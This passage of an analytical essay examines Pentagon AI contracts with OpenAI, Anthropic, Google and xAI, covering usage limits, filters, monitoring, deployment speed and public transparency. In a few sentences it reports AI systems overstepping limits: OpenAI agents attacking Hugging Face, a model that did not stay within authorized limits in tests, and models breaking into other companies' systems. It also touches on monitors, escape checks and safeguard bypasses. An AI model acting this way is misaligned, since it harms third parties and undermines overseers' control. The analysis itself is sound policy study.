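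How much control the human has also matters. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. In a paper cited by Axios, the group argues that an operator without a few seconds to think can "collapse into a rubber-stamping function". OpenAI's published passages set no minimum time.

The surveillance terms are stronger than they were at signing. The original passage barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An addition announced on 2 March bars intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sources. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whose comments thezvi reproduces, thinks the limit on purchased data goes beyond current law. If the law changed, a limit like that could hold up better than the weapons clause, because it doesn't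 depend on the law forbidding anything.

But Carson also read the new wording as an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would. The clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, where "surveillance" means intercepting communications, so a lawyer could argue that analyzing purchased location records isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time. The ban might therefore not cover a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip. Carson still called the addition an improvement if officials apply it in good faith.

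OpenAI also says that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, can't use its services without a new agreement. If that is true, OpenAI can refuse service to the agencies most likely to want surveillance tools, regardless of changes in the law.

Hosting the model only in the cloud is another restriction that doesn't depend on the law. OpenAI argues that it keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons, because a weapon would need the model on board. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks the restriction makes little difference, since a model used this way would run in the cloud regardless. A model in a data center could also choose targets for drones that fly themselves with simpler software. Still, every request to a cloud model passes through servers where a filter can check it, unlike requests to a model installed on a vehicle.

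The filters are OpenAI's strongest protection if they work as the company describes. It says it runs them and can update them, so it could go on blocking a use that Congress had just made legal. OpenAI describes this power in its explanation of the agreement, but the contract passages it published don't include it. According to thezvi, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over "all lawful use" because they believed such a clause would make it a breach to build filters that deliberately refuse lawful requests. He doesn't endorse that reading. If it is right, OpenAI can decide only how to stop unlawful uses. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon has agreed to respect any refusal, even of a lawful request. Even if that is true, a lab that used this discretion freely would risk being excluded as Anthropic was.

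OpenAI also promises cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It doesn't say whether they read live requests, review samples later or mainly advise. The only concrete detail is that they will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like advising than approving individual uses. A change in the law wouldn't remove these researchers, but officials could make their role meaningless by limiting what they see.

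The last resort is to end the contract, which OpenAI says it could do if the government broke the terms, as with any contract. OpenAI would first have to find out about the breach, and a use that became lawful under a new policy might not count as one. Ending the contract would also cut off every user, including clerks and cyber defenders who had done nothing wrong, so a company would probably tolerate small violations. Being able to suspend a single unit's access for a week would be more useful to a safety team, but the published passages include nothing like it.

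### Google's missing veto and OpenAI's redacted section

Google's agreement gives it no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026), which relays The Information's report. Turner, the DeepMind researcher who later resigned, posted that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language", as Axios reported.

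Anthropic also offered to give up a veto, in almost the same words, according to testimony by Sarah Heck, its head of policy. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a blog post on the court filings, Anthropic proposed to tell the Pentagon in the contract that its license gave it no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Anthropic could accept this because it wanted its two bans elsewhere in the contract. A ban lets a company object that the customer has broken the deal, without giving it a say over any particular mission. Google gave up the veto without getting a firm ban in return.

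Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in that it covers autonomous weapons "including target selection", while OpenAI's published weapons clause doesn't mention target selection. But Google's wording is only that its AI "should not" be used for this without appropriate human oversight, and the reports don't mention anyone who decides what is appropriate.

The "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract is blacked out. It might set out who reviews the logs, how cleared staff raise concerns and when OpenAI may cut off access, or it might equally describe how the Pentagon supervises OpenAI's engineers. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but the government had not handed over their contracts for classified networks, so this doesn't yet show that those companies accepted less oversight. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, told The Intercept that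 the company's red lines "are also reflected in our signed agreement", though the agreement may state them less firmly than the company's website does.

### What Anthropic could see and change

Anthropic gave the fullest public account of a lab's technical access to a classified network while trying to convince two courts that it had almost none. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, declared in March that Anthropic "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" for the military, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In its appeal, the company added that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

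Ramasamy compared Anthropic to a chef who can't change a cake once the waiter has served it, but can bake another. Anthropic can likewise train a new model, but the customer decides whether it replaces the old one.

According to the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, commercial versions of Claude have safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score and couldn't block anything. The scores stayed with the government, where Anthropic couldn't see them, and it isn't clear who, if anyone, read them. The monitor may be why thezvi reported in March that classifiers were checking Claude Gov's requests.

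Besides the claim about tampering during operations, which the government later dropped, Michael warned of "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic fed it new data. Anthropic answered that an installed model is static and can't change on its own. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case rested on distrust of the company.

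To prove that it was no threat to military operations, Anthropic had to show that it couldn't enforce its own red lines. Judge Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic's lack of access would also have limited its ability to fix a backdoor discovered in Claude Gov after installation. It could have warned the Pentagon and offered a new version, but only the government and its contractors could have switched off the old one.

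OpenAI promises to run and update its own filters on a classified system, an arrangement Claude Gov didn't have. This is technically possible if cleared staff work inside the network and the Pentagon lets them install updates. The most important thing the redacted section could reveal is probably whether OpenAI has that access in practice or only the Pentagon's agreement in principle.

### A strike and a question Amodei couldn't answer

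An American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. When Bloomberg asked Amodei in June about Claude's role, he replied that "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He also said that the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that his reason was that a human makes the final decision. It also notes that the Pentagon hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with a platform that runs Claude.

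Amodei could give both answers because Anthropic's ban covered only weapons that act without a human. Anything Claude did before a person approved the strike was within the rules, so he didn't need to know what it had done. This made the ban easy to follow, but it left the company with no rule about how carefully a person must check a target Claude had helped choose.

More access might not have saved the school. The Pentagon's preliminary inquiry blamed the United States and found that outdated targeting data may have sent the missile there, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, citing the *New York Times*. The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy. If old data caused the mistake, a lab employee reading the prompts would have seen an ordinary request about a military site. Catching the error would have required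 current information about the block, which intelligence analysts are more likely to have than a lab is.

### Whether the labs' safety frameworks apply

A lab's safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is its published plan for testing models for dangerous abilities and matching safeguards to them. These plans deal mainly with what a model could help a criminal, a terrorist or a foreign spy do, or what it might do by itself, and much less with whether a military customer uses the model well.

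The tests for dangerous abilities should still apply to a government variant, because it has mostly the same abilities as the public model, but the conclusions may not. If a lab decides that a public model is safe to release partly because of request blocking and abuse monitoring, and the classified copy has neither, the lab would have to assess that copy again. Someone with a clearance would have to do this on the network where the model runs.

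Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to loosen its usage policy for a government customer if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, whether the agency will keep talking to the company, how the agency prevents misuse and mistakes, and how independent its overseers are. The exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, which explicitly ties government work to the framework. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at Level 3 in May 2025, so on a plain reading its most capable models don't qualify.

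Anthropic's public page, dated 16 March 2026, lists the ban on "malicious cyber operations" among the restrictions that still apply to government customers. But the court found that by January the policy for Pentagon users already allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic may not consider lawful military hacking malicious, or the Pentagon may have had separate terms. Either way, someone who read only the public policy wouldn't have known what Anthropic allowed the military to do.

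OpenAI's published contract passages don't name any safety framework. The "safety and oversight protocols" in the opening clause could include OpenAI's framework, but the wording doesn't commit the Pentagon to it.

### Who decides, and who may know why

In public accounts, executives decide on military work and safety teams at most advise them. According to thezvi, OpenAI opened talks on its classified agreement on a Wednesday and signed it that Friday. OpenAI says it had already been working on safeguards for classified use, but two days would leave a safety team little time to study the final terms.

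Since then, the company has hired people who know the Pentagon well. Caroline Zier, who leads its national security strategic initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast. The outlet's headline says she leads OpenAI's limits on military AI, but the article describes a strategy job and doesn't identify anyone at OpenAI who could block a use. In its July principles, OpenAI claims only a modest role in decisions on AI in national security, which is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

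At Anthropic, the decision seems to have gone to Amodei, the chief executive, rather than to a safety researcher. Michael claimed on social media that 15 witnesses heard Amodei say he would consider an exception to a red line if a missile was about to kill millions of Americans. Heck, however, testified that Anthropic never wanted a role in approving operations. Google's senior managers approved its deal. There is no public account of how xAI decides.

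Clearances complicate these decisions, because a researcher may share secrets only with people who are cleared for them and need them for their work. Suppose a cleared researcher at a lab notices a series of requests that looks like surveillance of Americans. If the requests are classified, she can't describe them to an uncleared head of safety. She may be able to tell him she thinks the lab should stop serving a customer, but he would have to trust her without seeing the evidence, and even the customer's name might be secret.

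She could still tell a senior manager at the lab. Companies cleared for classified work generally need a few senior managers with clearances, who could hear the details if officials agreed that they needed to know. But these managers may be the people who negotiated the contract. She could also go to the agency's inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, which can investigate secret programs. Those outside channels do more to protect the public than to help the lab act, because the lab may not learn the outcome.

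Before signing a contract, a lab could arrange for its head of safety to be cleared and ask the Pentagon to approve an unclassified monthly count of blocked requests by type. A manager who saw 40 blocked surveillance requests in one month and 400 in the next would know that something had changed without seeing any of the requests. The lab and the Pentagon could also agree that a cleared researcher may pause a particular use for a few days without explaining the pause to uncleared colleagues. The parts of the contracts that the government has withheld might include such terms.

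### One doubtful request under four contracts

In a hypothetical case, an officer on a classified network uploads 200 proposed targets and asks a model to rank them for a strike that night, with a one-line justification for each. The file on one building includes a four-year-old satellite photo of a barracks and a newer note that lists the address as a school. The colonel who will approve the list has 100 minutes, or 30 seconds per target, which would easily satisfy a five-second rule.

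The model might point out the conflict between the photo and the note, depending on its training and on whether a one-line answer leaves room for that. The contracts affect that first answer only where the Pentagon has asked for changes to the model or its instructions.

The request breaks no rule in OpenAI's published terms, because the colonel makes the decision. An OpenAI filter could flag a targeting request that mentions a school, and a cleared researcher, if one was on duty, might see the alert before the strike and call the colonel's command. She could also tighten the filter for the next request. But since the colonel hasn't broken the contract, the researcher could suspend the model only if OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards extends that far.

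Google's wording mentions target selection but calls only for appropriate human oversight, which the Pentagon would say the colonel provides. Google might never learn of the request. If one of its filters had blocked the request, the government could have asked Google to change the filter.

Under Anthropic's old terms, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare doesn't apply either, because a human approves the strike. The monitor might give the prompt a high risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see it. The company might hear about the strike from the press and have no way to tell whether Claude had ranked the building. For xAI, the only limit the press reports suggest is the law, and the officer may have broken no law if he didn't notice the note about the school.

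If the colonel were removed and software passed the ranked list straight to armed drones, this would breach Anthropic's old contract. Google could object that its AI should not be used this way, though lawyers doubt that its contract's wording binds the Pentagon. The strike would breach OpenAI's contract only if law or policy required human control in that situation, although OpenAI's filters might block the request anyway. If xAI accepted any lawful use, its terms would allow the strike as long as it was legal.

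The wording matters much more in this second case, but a breach has no consequences until somebody notices it. Anthropic had the firmest ban but could not see the requests. OpenAI says it can see them, but the Pentagon can partly rewrite the limit on weapons in OpenAI's published terms. On the public record, no lab has had both a flat ban and its own way to check that officials obeyed it.

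## Whether defense contracts make labs deploy faster

Before a lab deploys a model on a classified network, its safety team can still hold the model back until it passes their tests. Testing takes time, and critics of defense work expect the Pentagon to be impatient.

If a contract shortens a lab's tests before public release, everyone who uses the model is exposed to faults that those tests would have found. If it shortens the later work of adapting the model for government use and checking it before installation, the risk falls mainly on the military and the people affected by its operations.

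Defense contracts could make labs deploy faster in several ways. A fixed delivery date makes it harder for staff to delay a system if they find a fault shortly before it is due. A buyer who always wants the newest model creates a new deadline with each release. When several labs supply the same customer, a lab that spends an extra month on testing may lose users to a rival. Officials who think the country is racing China may also see the delay itself as a danger.

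### The 30-day target

In the AI strategy he signed on 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach troops "within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). The Pentagon must also treat this as "a primary procurement criterion" when it buys models. The same strategy demanded "any lawful use" language.

Other parts of the memo also favor faster deployment. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Seven showcase projects, including GenAI.mil, had six months to produce a first demonstration and must report their deployment speed every month. He also ordered measures of usage, mission impact and "model objectivity", but no specific measure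 of how often a model is wrong.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a model's behavior matches what people intend, so they could read this as accepting some mismatch. But the sentence comes from a passage about learning speed and cycle times, so he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices.

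The 30 days start at public release, when the lab's own pre-release testing should already be over, so the target leaves less time for adapting the model and for the government's checks. The Pentagon could meet the target without cutting tests by starting this work before release, which would give government testers more time with new models. The NSA's voluntary program already allows up to 30 days of early access to models with strong hacking abilities.

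The testing workload could still be a problem. Suppose four companies each release a new version every two months, and the Pentagon wants every version on one unclassified and two classified networks. That makes 72 installations a year, or more than one a week. Unless the Pentagon hires more testers as it adds suppliers, testers will have less time for each one.

### How quickly the models arrived

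The Pentagon deployed AI tools on GenAI.mil far more slowly than its target. ChatGPT launched on 31 August, more than six months after work began and about two months later than OpenAI had expected. Grok took nearly nine months from its December agreement. In June, Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* reported that GPT-5.4 had just become available to federal users on Amazon's government cloud. OpenAI began the limited release of GPT-5.6 that same month.

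A former defense official described the preparation to Nextgov as "arduous". Staff have to find computing resources, track users and their security conditions, gather data and anticipate what people will ask for. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the NSA looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

On the day ChatGPT and Grok joined the site, an official told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving at "wartime speed". But a first installation is harder than an update, so the next versions will be a better test of the 30-day target.

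Classified work changed models faster. Trump had allowed up to six months to phase out Anthropic's models, and the full switch ran slightly over, with about 90% done by 10 September. But according to Vincent, Michael said that all the work on Maven, the software that helps plan strikes, had moved "months ago", well before ChatGPT reached the website for office work.

There are harmless explanations for this. Maven already ran on approved classified servers, and its design lets Palantir swap models. But Michael praised the replacements for their popularity and speed, neither of which shows how often they make mistakes with targets, and the Pentagon has published no comparison of the models' errors.

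The haste came mostly from the Pentagon's decision to exclude a supplier. A contract that continued normally would not have set such a deadline. Officials have since tried to avoid depending on one company. When Claude was the only model in classified use, a delay by Anthropic would have left the Pentagon with an older version. Now officials can use another lab's model while they wait, so a delay hurts the Pentagon less and the late lab more.

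Signing an agreement doesn't always put a model into use. Reflection, one of the eight companies in the May agreements, hadn't yet released a model at the time, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

### OpenAI's rushed agreement

The day after OpenAI agreed to its classified deal, Altman said in a public question session on X that it was "definitely rushed" and that "the optics don't look good". According to Fortune, he said OpenAI had moved quickly to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

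Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, publicly accused the company of accepting "all lawful purposes" and then using "window dressing" to make the deal look more restrictive than it was.

OpenAI rushed the contract's wording, but nobody has shown that it cut short its tests of a model. Still, contract terms decide what a safety team can see and stop after deployment, so a lab can weaken its safeguards by signing too soon even if it tests the model thoroughly. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI was renegotiating within days. It could apparently have obtained the missing terms by negotiating longer before it signed.

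### What the contracts are worth

Anthropic's defense contract is small relative to its revenue, so the money alone probably gives the company little reason to deploy faster. Anthropic described its 2025 award as a two-year agreement with a $200 million ceiling, or at most $100 million a year on average. The company put its revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion in February 2026, so the contract could bring in up to about 0.7% of that. Fortune (2026) reported that losing it would not be "a huge blow" to a company on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year.

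The Pentagon committed far less than the ceiling. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal procurement data, lists $1,999,998 obligated (legally committed) to Anthropic at the time of the award. It gives the same figure for Google, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported just under $2 million for OpenAI.

As of 31 March 2026, HigherGov still showed only $2.0 million obligated under OpenAI's agreement, although the Pentagon had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. It listed the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, one dollar more than the original obligation, even though the Pentagon had announced $200 million. The total could be higher, because the Pentagon may have paid for later work through other agreements, including classified ones that don't appear in public data.

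Exclusion is a much bigger financial threat. When Anthropic sued in March 2026, its executives said in court filings that Pentagon blacklisting could cost it billions in sales and harm its reputation (Reuters, in The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*).

| Amount | What it represents | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Obligated to Anthropic at the award | 0.01% |
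| $100 million a year | The full ceiling, spread over two years | 0.7% |
| More than $150 million a year | Existing and expected Pentagon business that Anthropic expected to lose at once | 1.1% |
| More than $500 million a year | Expected public-sector business that could shrink or disappear | 3.6% |
| "Multiple billions" in 2026, taken as at least $2 billion | Possible loss across the whole company | 14% or more |

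The $150 million loss is larger than the contract's yearly ceiling, probably because it includes contracts that Anthropic expected to win. Anthropic also lost business from companies that have nothing to do with weapons. One partner dropped Claude from a Food and Drug Administration project, ending expected sales of $100 million or more. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers wrote to Anthropic with worries about the designation.

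Anthropic made these estimates while trying to persuade a judge that it needed urgent help. Some were based on Hegseth's wider commercial ban, which turned out to have no legal basis, and Anthropic's successful share listing in November suggests that investors remained confident. But in March, executives at rival labs didn't know how the dispute would end, and they could see how much a quarrel with the Pentagon might cost.

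Fear of losing Pentagon work gives labs a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, but a weaker reason to test less. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for insisting on restrictions, while xAI kept its place on GenAI.mil and its classified agreement despite Grok's long delay on the platform. If officials began to exclude labs for late deliveries too, defense money would have much more effect on how fast labs deploy.

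### Labs that waited or walked away

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 while under contract to the Pentagon. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

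The contract evidently didn't prevent either decision. The first followed a public embarrassment, and OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to avoid another embarrassment, so neither decision shows how it would treat a problem that only its own testers knew about. The Pentagon's 30-day target also applies only once a model is publicly released, so it gave OpenAI no reason to go ahead with the release it shelved.

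On 11 February 2026, Google told the government it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for software that turns spoken commands into instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. It cited a lack of resources. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, internal records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

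Google doesn't seem to have suffered for turning down the drone contest. It signed its agreement for classified networks in April, on the same day Bloomberg reported on the contest. So a lab can turn down one military project and still win another, at least if it gives the government an uncontroversial reason. Google's earlier refusal cost it more. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, then a contract to analyze drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. Palantir took over the work, which Tom's Hardware values at $13 billion today.

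The drone contest is better evidence of which work a lab will accept than of how fast it delivers. A company that can leave a project can probably also insist on another month of tests, but none of the labs has publicly described insisting on more tests before a Pentagon delivery.

### The military's own testing rules

The Pentagon's own rules could slow a deployment. Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that work with some autonomy. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and again after significant changes. Senior officials must review most weapons that would select and attack targets without further human involvement, both before development and before troops get them.

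This could add a lot of time to an autonomous drone project, but most of what the labs supply isn't a weapon. The directive doesn't cover unarmed systems or cyber tools, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot, a program that summarizes intelligence or an agent that looks for network flaws. It probably doesn't apply to a model that ranks targets for a colonel to approve either, unless the model is built into the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, need testing but generally don't need the senior reviews.

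Officials can also loosen the directive. The deputy secretary may waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. Because the directive is Pentagon policy and not a statute, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive parts of it. In his January memo, Hegseth didn't mention the directive, but he ordered the CDAO to align all existing AI policy with the new strategy. In remarks reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" systems that troops use securely and within the law. He didn't mention testing, though some is needed to ensure that a system is truthful.

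The security tests for GenAI.mil were the checks that visibly took time in 2026. They help with control as well as secrecy, because the NSA looks for ways a model might escape. But a model that passes them can still give an officer a wrong answer.

### Commercial and military pressure

A lab with no military customers would still hurry to release models, because its rivals release new ones every few months and its business customers can switch to them. Anthropic's exclusion offers a rough way to separate this commercial pressure from the Pentagon's. Anthropic lost its main military customer in March 2026, yet it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. If Pentagon demand had been setting its pace, the exclusion should have slowed these releases.

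This is only one company, and it may have released models quickly to reassure customers worried by the dispute. But in the Pentagon's strategy, Hegseth also attributed the military race to "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" and planned to take advantage of the "hundreds of billions" that private companies are investing.

The Pentagon has more influence over what happens after a public release. It can set a date for the government version, reward the suppliers that meet it and waive its own checks. Installing a model hastily may do only modest damage if it is used for ordinary office work, and OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. But a hurried update in Maven could do far more harm.

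### Whether contracts speed a race with China

Contracts might also speed up AI development indirectly by leading other countries to hurry. A Chinese planner who reads that American troops will get each new model within 30 days has a reason to demand the same speed. American officials may then cite that response to justify their own rush.

One alternative is to build the most advanced AI jointly with other countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that a project shared by the US and its allies could be safer and less adversarial than projects led by big technology companies or individual states. He would combine it with an international agency to check that countries regulate AI properly, and would deny advanced chips to those that don't. The last step in his plan is to reach agreements with adversaries.

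Current Pentagon contracts resemble the national approach Belfield wants to avoid, since they are meant to give the US a military advantage. But he is concerned with who trains the most powerful models, while the Pentagon mostly buys models that companies would have trained anyway. He expected a single training run to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions later, so even a fully paid $200 million contract wouldn't cover one.

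People who favor faster adoption reply that rivals will race whatever the United States does. Chinese companies are competing for their own customers, and China's armed forces would want AI regardless of what the Pentagon bought. If that is right, the United States would only give up its lead by holding back.

The disagreement is about how much a rival would respond. Suppose the US delays every new military model by *d* days to test it longer, and the rival delays its own by a fraction *r* of that. The American lead shrinks by (1 − *r*)*d*. With a delay of 60 days:

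| Rival's response | Lead lost by the US | Extra testing time for the rival's models |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0: races regardless | 60 days | None |
| *r* = 0.5: slows by half as much | 30 days | 30 days |
| *r* = 1: matches the delay | None | 60 days |

Belfield's inspections and chip controls would raise *r* by giving countries something to gain from slowing down and a way to check that others had slowed down too. The Pentagon assumes in its strategy that *r* is close to zero, since Hegseth expects a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". Neither Belfield nor the Pentagon has a good measurement of *r*.

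The value of *r* may also differ between training models and fielding them. Chinese labs that compete for customers would probably keep training new models even if the Pentagon bought no models. Military adoption depends more on what the other side does, and a commander who believes his opponent installs a new model every month has a reason to skip tests of his own models.

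## What the public can no longer see

If a commander skips testing a new model, people outside the military will probably never hear about it. The public normally learns about a model from system cards, usage policies, independent tests and incident reports. For models on classified networks, most of this information is missing.

| Source | Public model | Model on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
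| System card | The lab usually publishes one at release | Apparently none, though the public model's card may describe much the same model |
| Usage policy | On the lab's website | Exceptions are in contracts, and the public has seen only parts of those |
| Independent tests | Anyone with an account can run them | Only people with access to the network can run them |
| Incident reports | Labs published several in 2026 | The military decides what to release |

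The missing system cards matter more for some labs than for others. If Google supplies its commercial models, as it told Reuters, the public cards describe the same trained models, and outsiders lack only information about the settings and filters. Claude Gov was a separate version, probably with further training, so the cards for Anthropic's public models are a weaker guide to it.

On its help page about usage policy exceptions for government customers, Anthropic doesn't list the agencies that have exceptions or promise to publish the terms. The only exception it describes is for foreign intelligence analysis. The Pentagon's permission for offensive cyber operations became clear from the court record after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out, and the public might still not know about it if they had stayed on good terms.

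Whether the public learns of an AI incident depends partly on who was harmed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems, but the affected companies could have gone public themselves. If a model on a classified network misreads a report, anyone harmed as a result may not know that a model was involved.

### The lawsuit over the contracts

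The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. It doesn't apply to companies, so a journalist can use it to request OpenAI's contract from the Pentagon but not test results from OpenAI. The Intercept sued for the labs' Pentagon contracts in April 2026, and by September the government had handed over more than 400 pages on the July 2025 agreements and their amendments.

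The documents reveal the most about what the labs and the Pentagon promised each other. The labs agreed to provide briefings, crisis simulations and risk forecasts, and the Pentagon may share its plans for future AI adoption with them. Some briefings take place in classified settings. Sophia Goodfriend told The Intercept that this seemed to be the first explicit account of how closely the two sides work together. The companies' public announcements in 2025 had revealed little of it.

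The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it blacked out the descriptions of products added later. Corporate confidentiality protects the supplier, and agencies normally consult a company before releasing its business information, so a lab that wanted the public to read these passages could tell the Pentagon it had no objection. OpenAI denied agreeing to "minimal refusal rates", but it did not give The Intercept the full contract, which could have settled the question.

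After about five months of litigation, the public could read many of the promises but very little about how they work in practice. Officials had blacked out OpenAI's "System Oversight" section and had not yet released Google's or xAI's classified contracts. Contracts also don't normally include a model's error rates or a log of blocked requests, and the government could probably withhold those on the same grounds.

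Anthropic's lawsuits revealed more about how a model runs on a classified network, but only because the company was in a public dispute with its customer.

Spending records give the public a little information. *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, by the journalist Jack Poulson, describes a $3.5 million contract under which OpenAI provided "AI platform training" to the military's hacking command. This was more than the $2 million obligated under OpenAI's much better-known Pentagon agreement, but hardly anyone had written about it. Readers need an account on the government's procurement website to see the record.

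Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reports that officials also deleted public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, citing national security exceptions in the procurement rules. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory answered a request for information about its generative AI work with pages of blacked-out text.

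### What suppliers must tell their customers

The federal government has had rules on what AI suppliers must disclose since December 2025, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an agency that buys a language model must ask the supplier for at least four things:

- the model's acceptable use policy
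- a card describing the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the rules

If the planned use calls for it, the agency can also request the developer's standing instructions to the model, the kinds of output that filters block, bias test results, and details of any training done abroad. A reseller may have to disclose changes of its own, such as extra filters or further training. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

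The supplier gives all this information to the buying agency, and OMB doesn't require the agency to publish it. The rules are also meant only to make models truthful and politically neutral, so a model could meet both requirements and still help an official compile illegal files on people.

OMB exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where feasible. By law, these include classified systems and those used in intelligence, military command and weapons, but not those used for routine business such as payroll. So the Pentagon probably has to collect these documents for a chatbot that fills in travel forms, but not for a model that ranks targets in Maven. The memo will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

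On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, issued three templates for applying the memo. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) says they contain a form on which officials choose what to ask for, wording for requests to suppliers, and contract clauses. Tenaglia called compliance mandatory but let each part of the Pentagon adapt the language to its purchases. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly.

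The guidance went to Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, among others, and both do much of their work on exempt systems. The Vanguard USA noted that the first press report on the templates didn't explain how they treat such systems. According to MeriTalk, the templates cover subcontractors, which matters for labs whose models reach the Pentagon through a cloud company or Palantir. OMB acknowledges that in such cases the agency may get only what the developer is willing to pass along.

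Civilian agencies have been more open than the Pentagon about their contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, took two rounds of public comment on its AI clause and changed it after industry objected. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the revised clause lets the government test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time. Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language in January 2026, but the Pentagon still hadn't published the wording when Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) appeared in February.

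Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, calls this approach "regulation by contract". She argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts with technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, more than laws or regulations do. If she is right, the public cannot see some of those rules when the contracts are secret.

### When a failure stays on a classified network

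Suppose an analyst notices that a model invents sources when she gives it a report longer than 50 pages. An ordinary customer could send the whole conversation to the lab, where engineers would reproduce the fault, look for its cause and try to fix it in the next version. But her report is secret, so she can show the conversation only to people with the right clearance.

Someone then has to write a harmless document that triggers the same fault. This takes time and may not work if the fault depends on some detail of the original. Meanwhile, a hospital using the public version of the model might get invented sources in its summaries of long patient records, and the engineers who could fix both versions may not know about the fault.

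Intelligence agencies can also have a reason to keep a flaw secret. The NSA reportedly used the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for years before it told Microsoft. A trick that gets past the safeguards of an American model may also work on a Chinese one, and an agency might want to keep it secret so it can use it there. The government already has a procedure for deciding when to tell software makers about flaws it has found, and it could extend that procedure to AI models.

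The Pentagon also seems to share lessons poorly within the government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that agencies collect and apply what they learn from buying AI. GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* lists the Pentagon among four agencies that the GAO told to require this.

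Outsiders cannot measure how often secrecy delays a fix. There seems to be no public case of officials finding a fault in a model on a classified network while the public version still had it. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because secrecy would hide any that occurred.

### An audit that did come out

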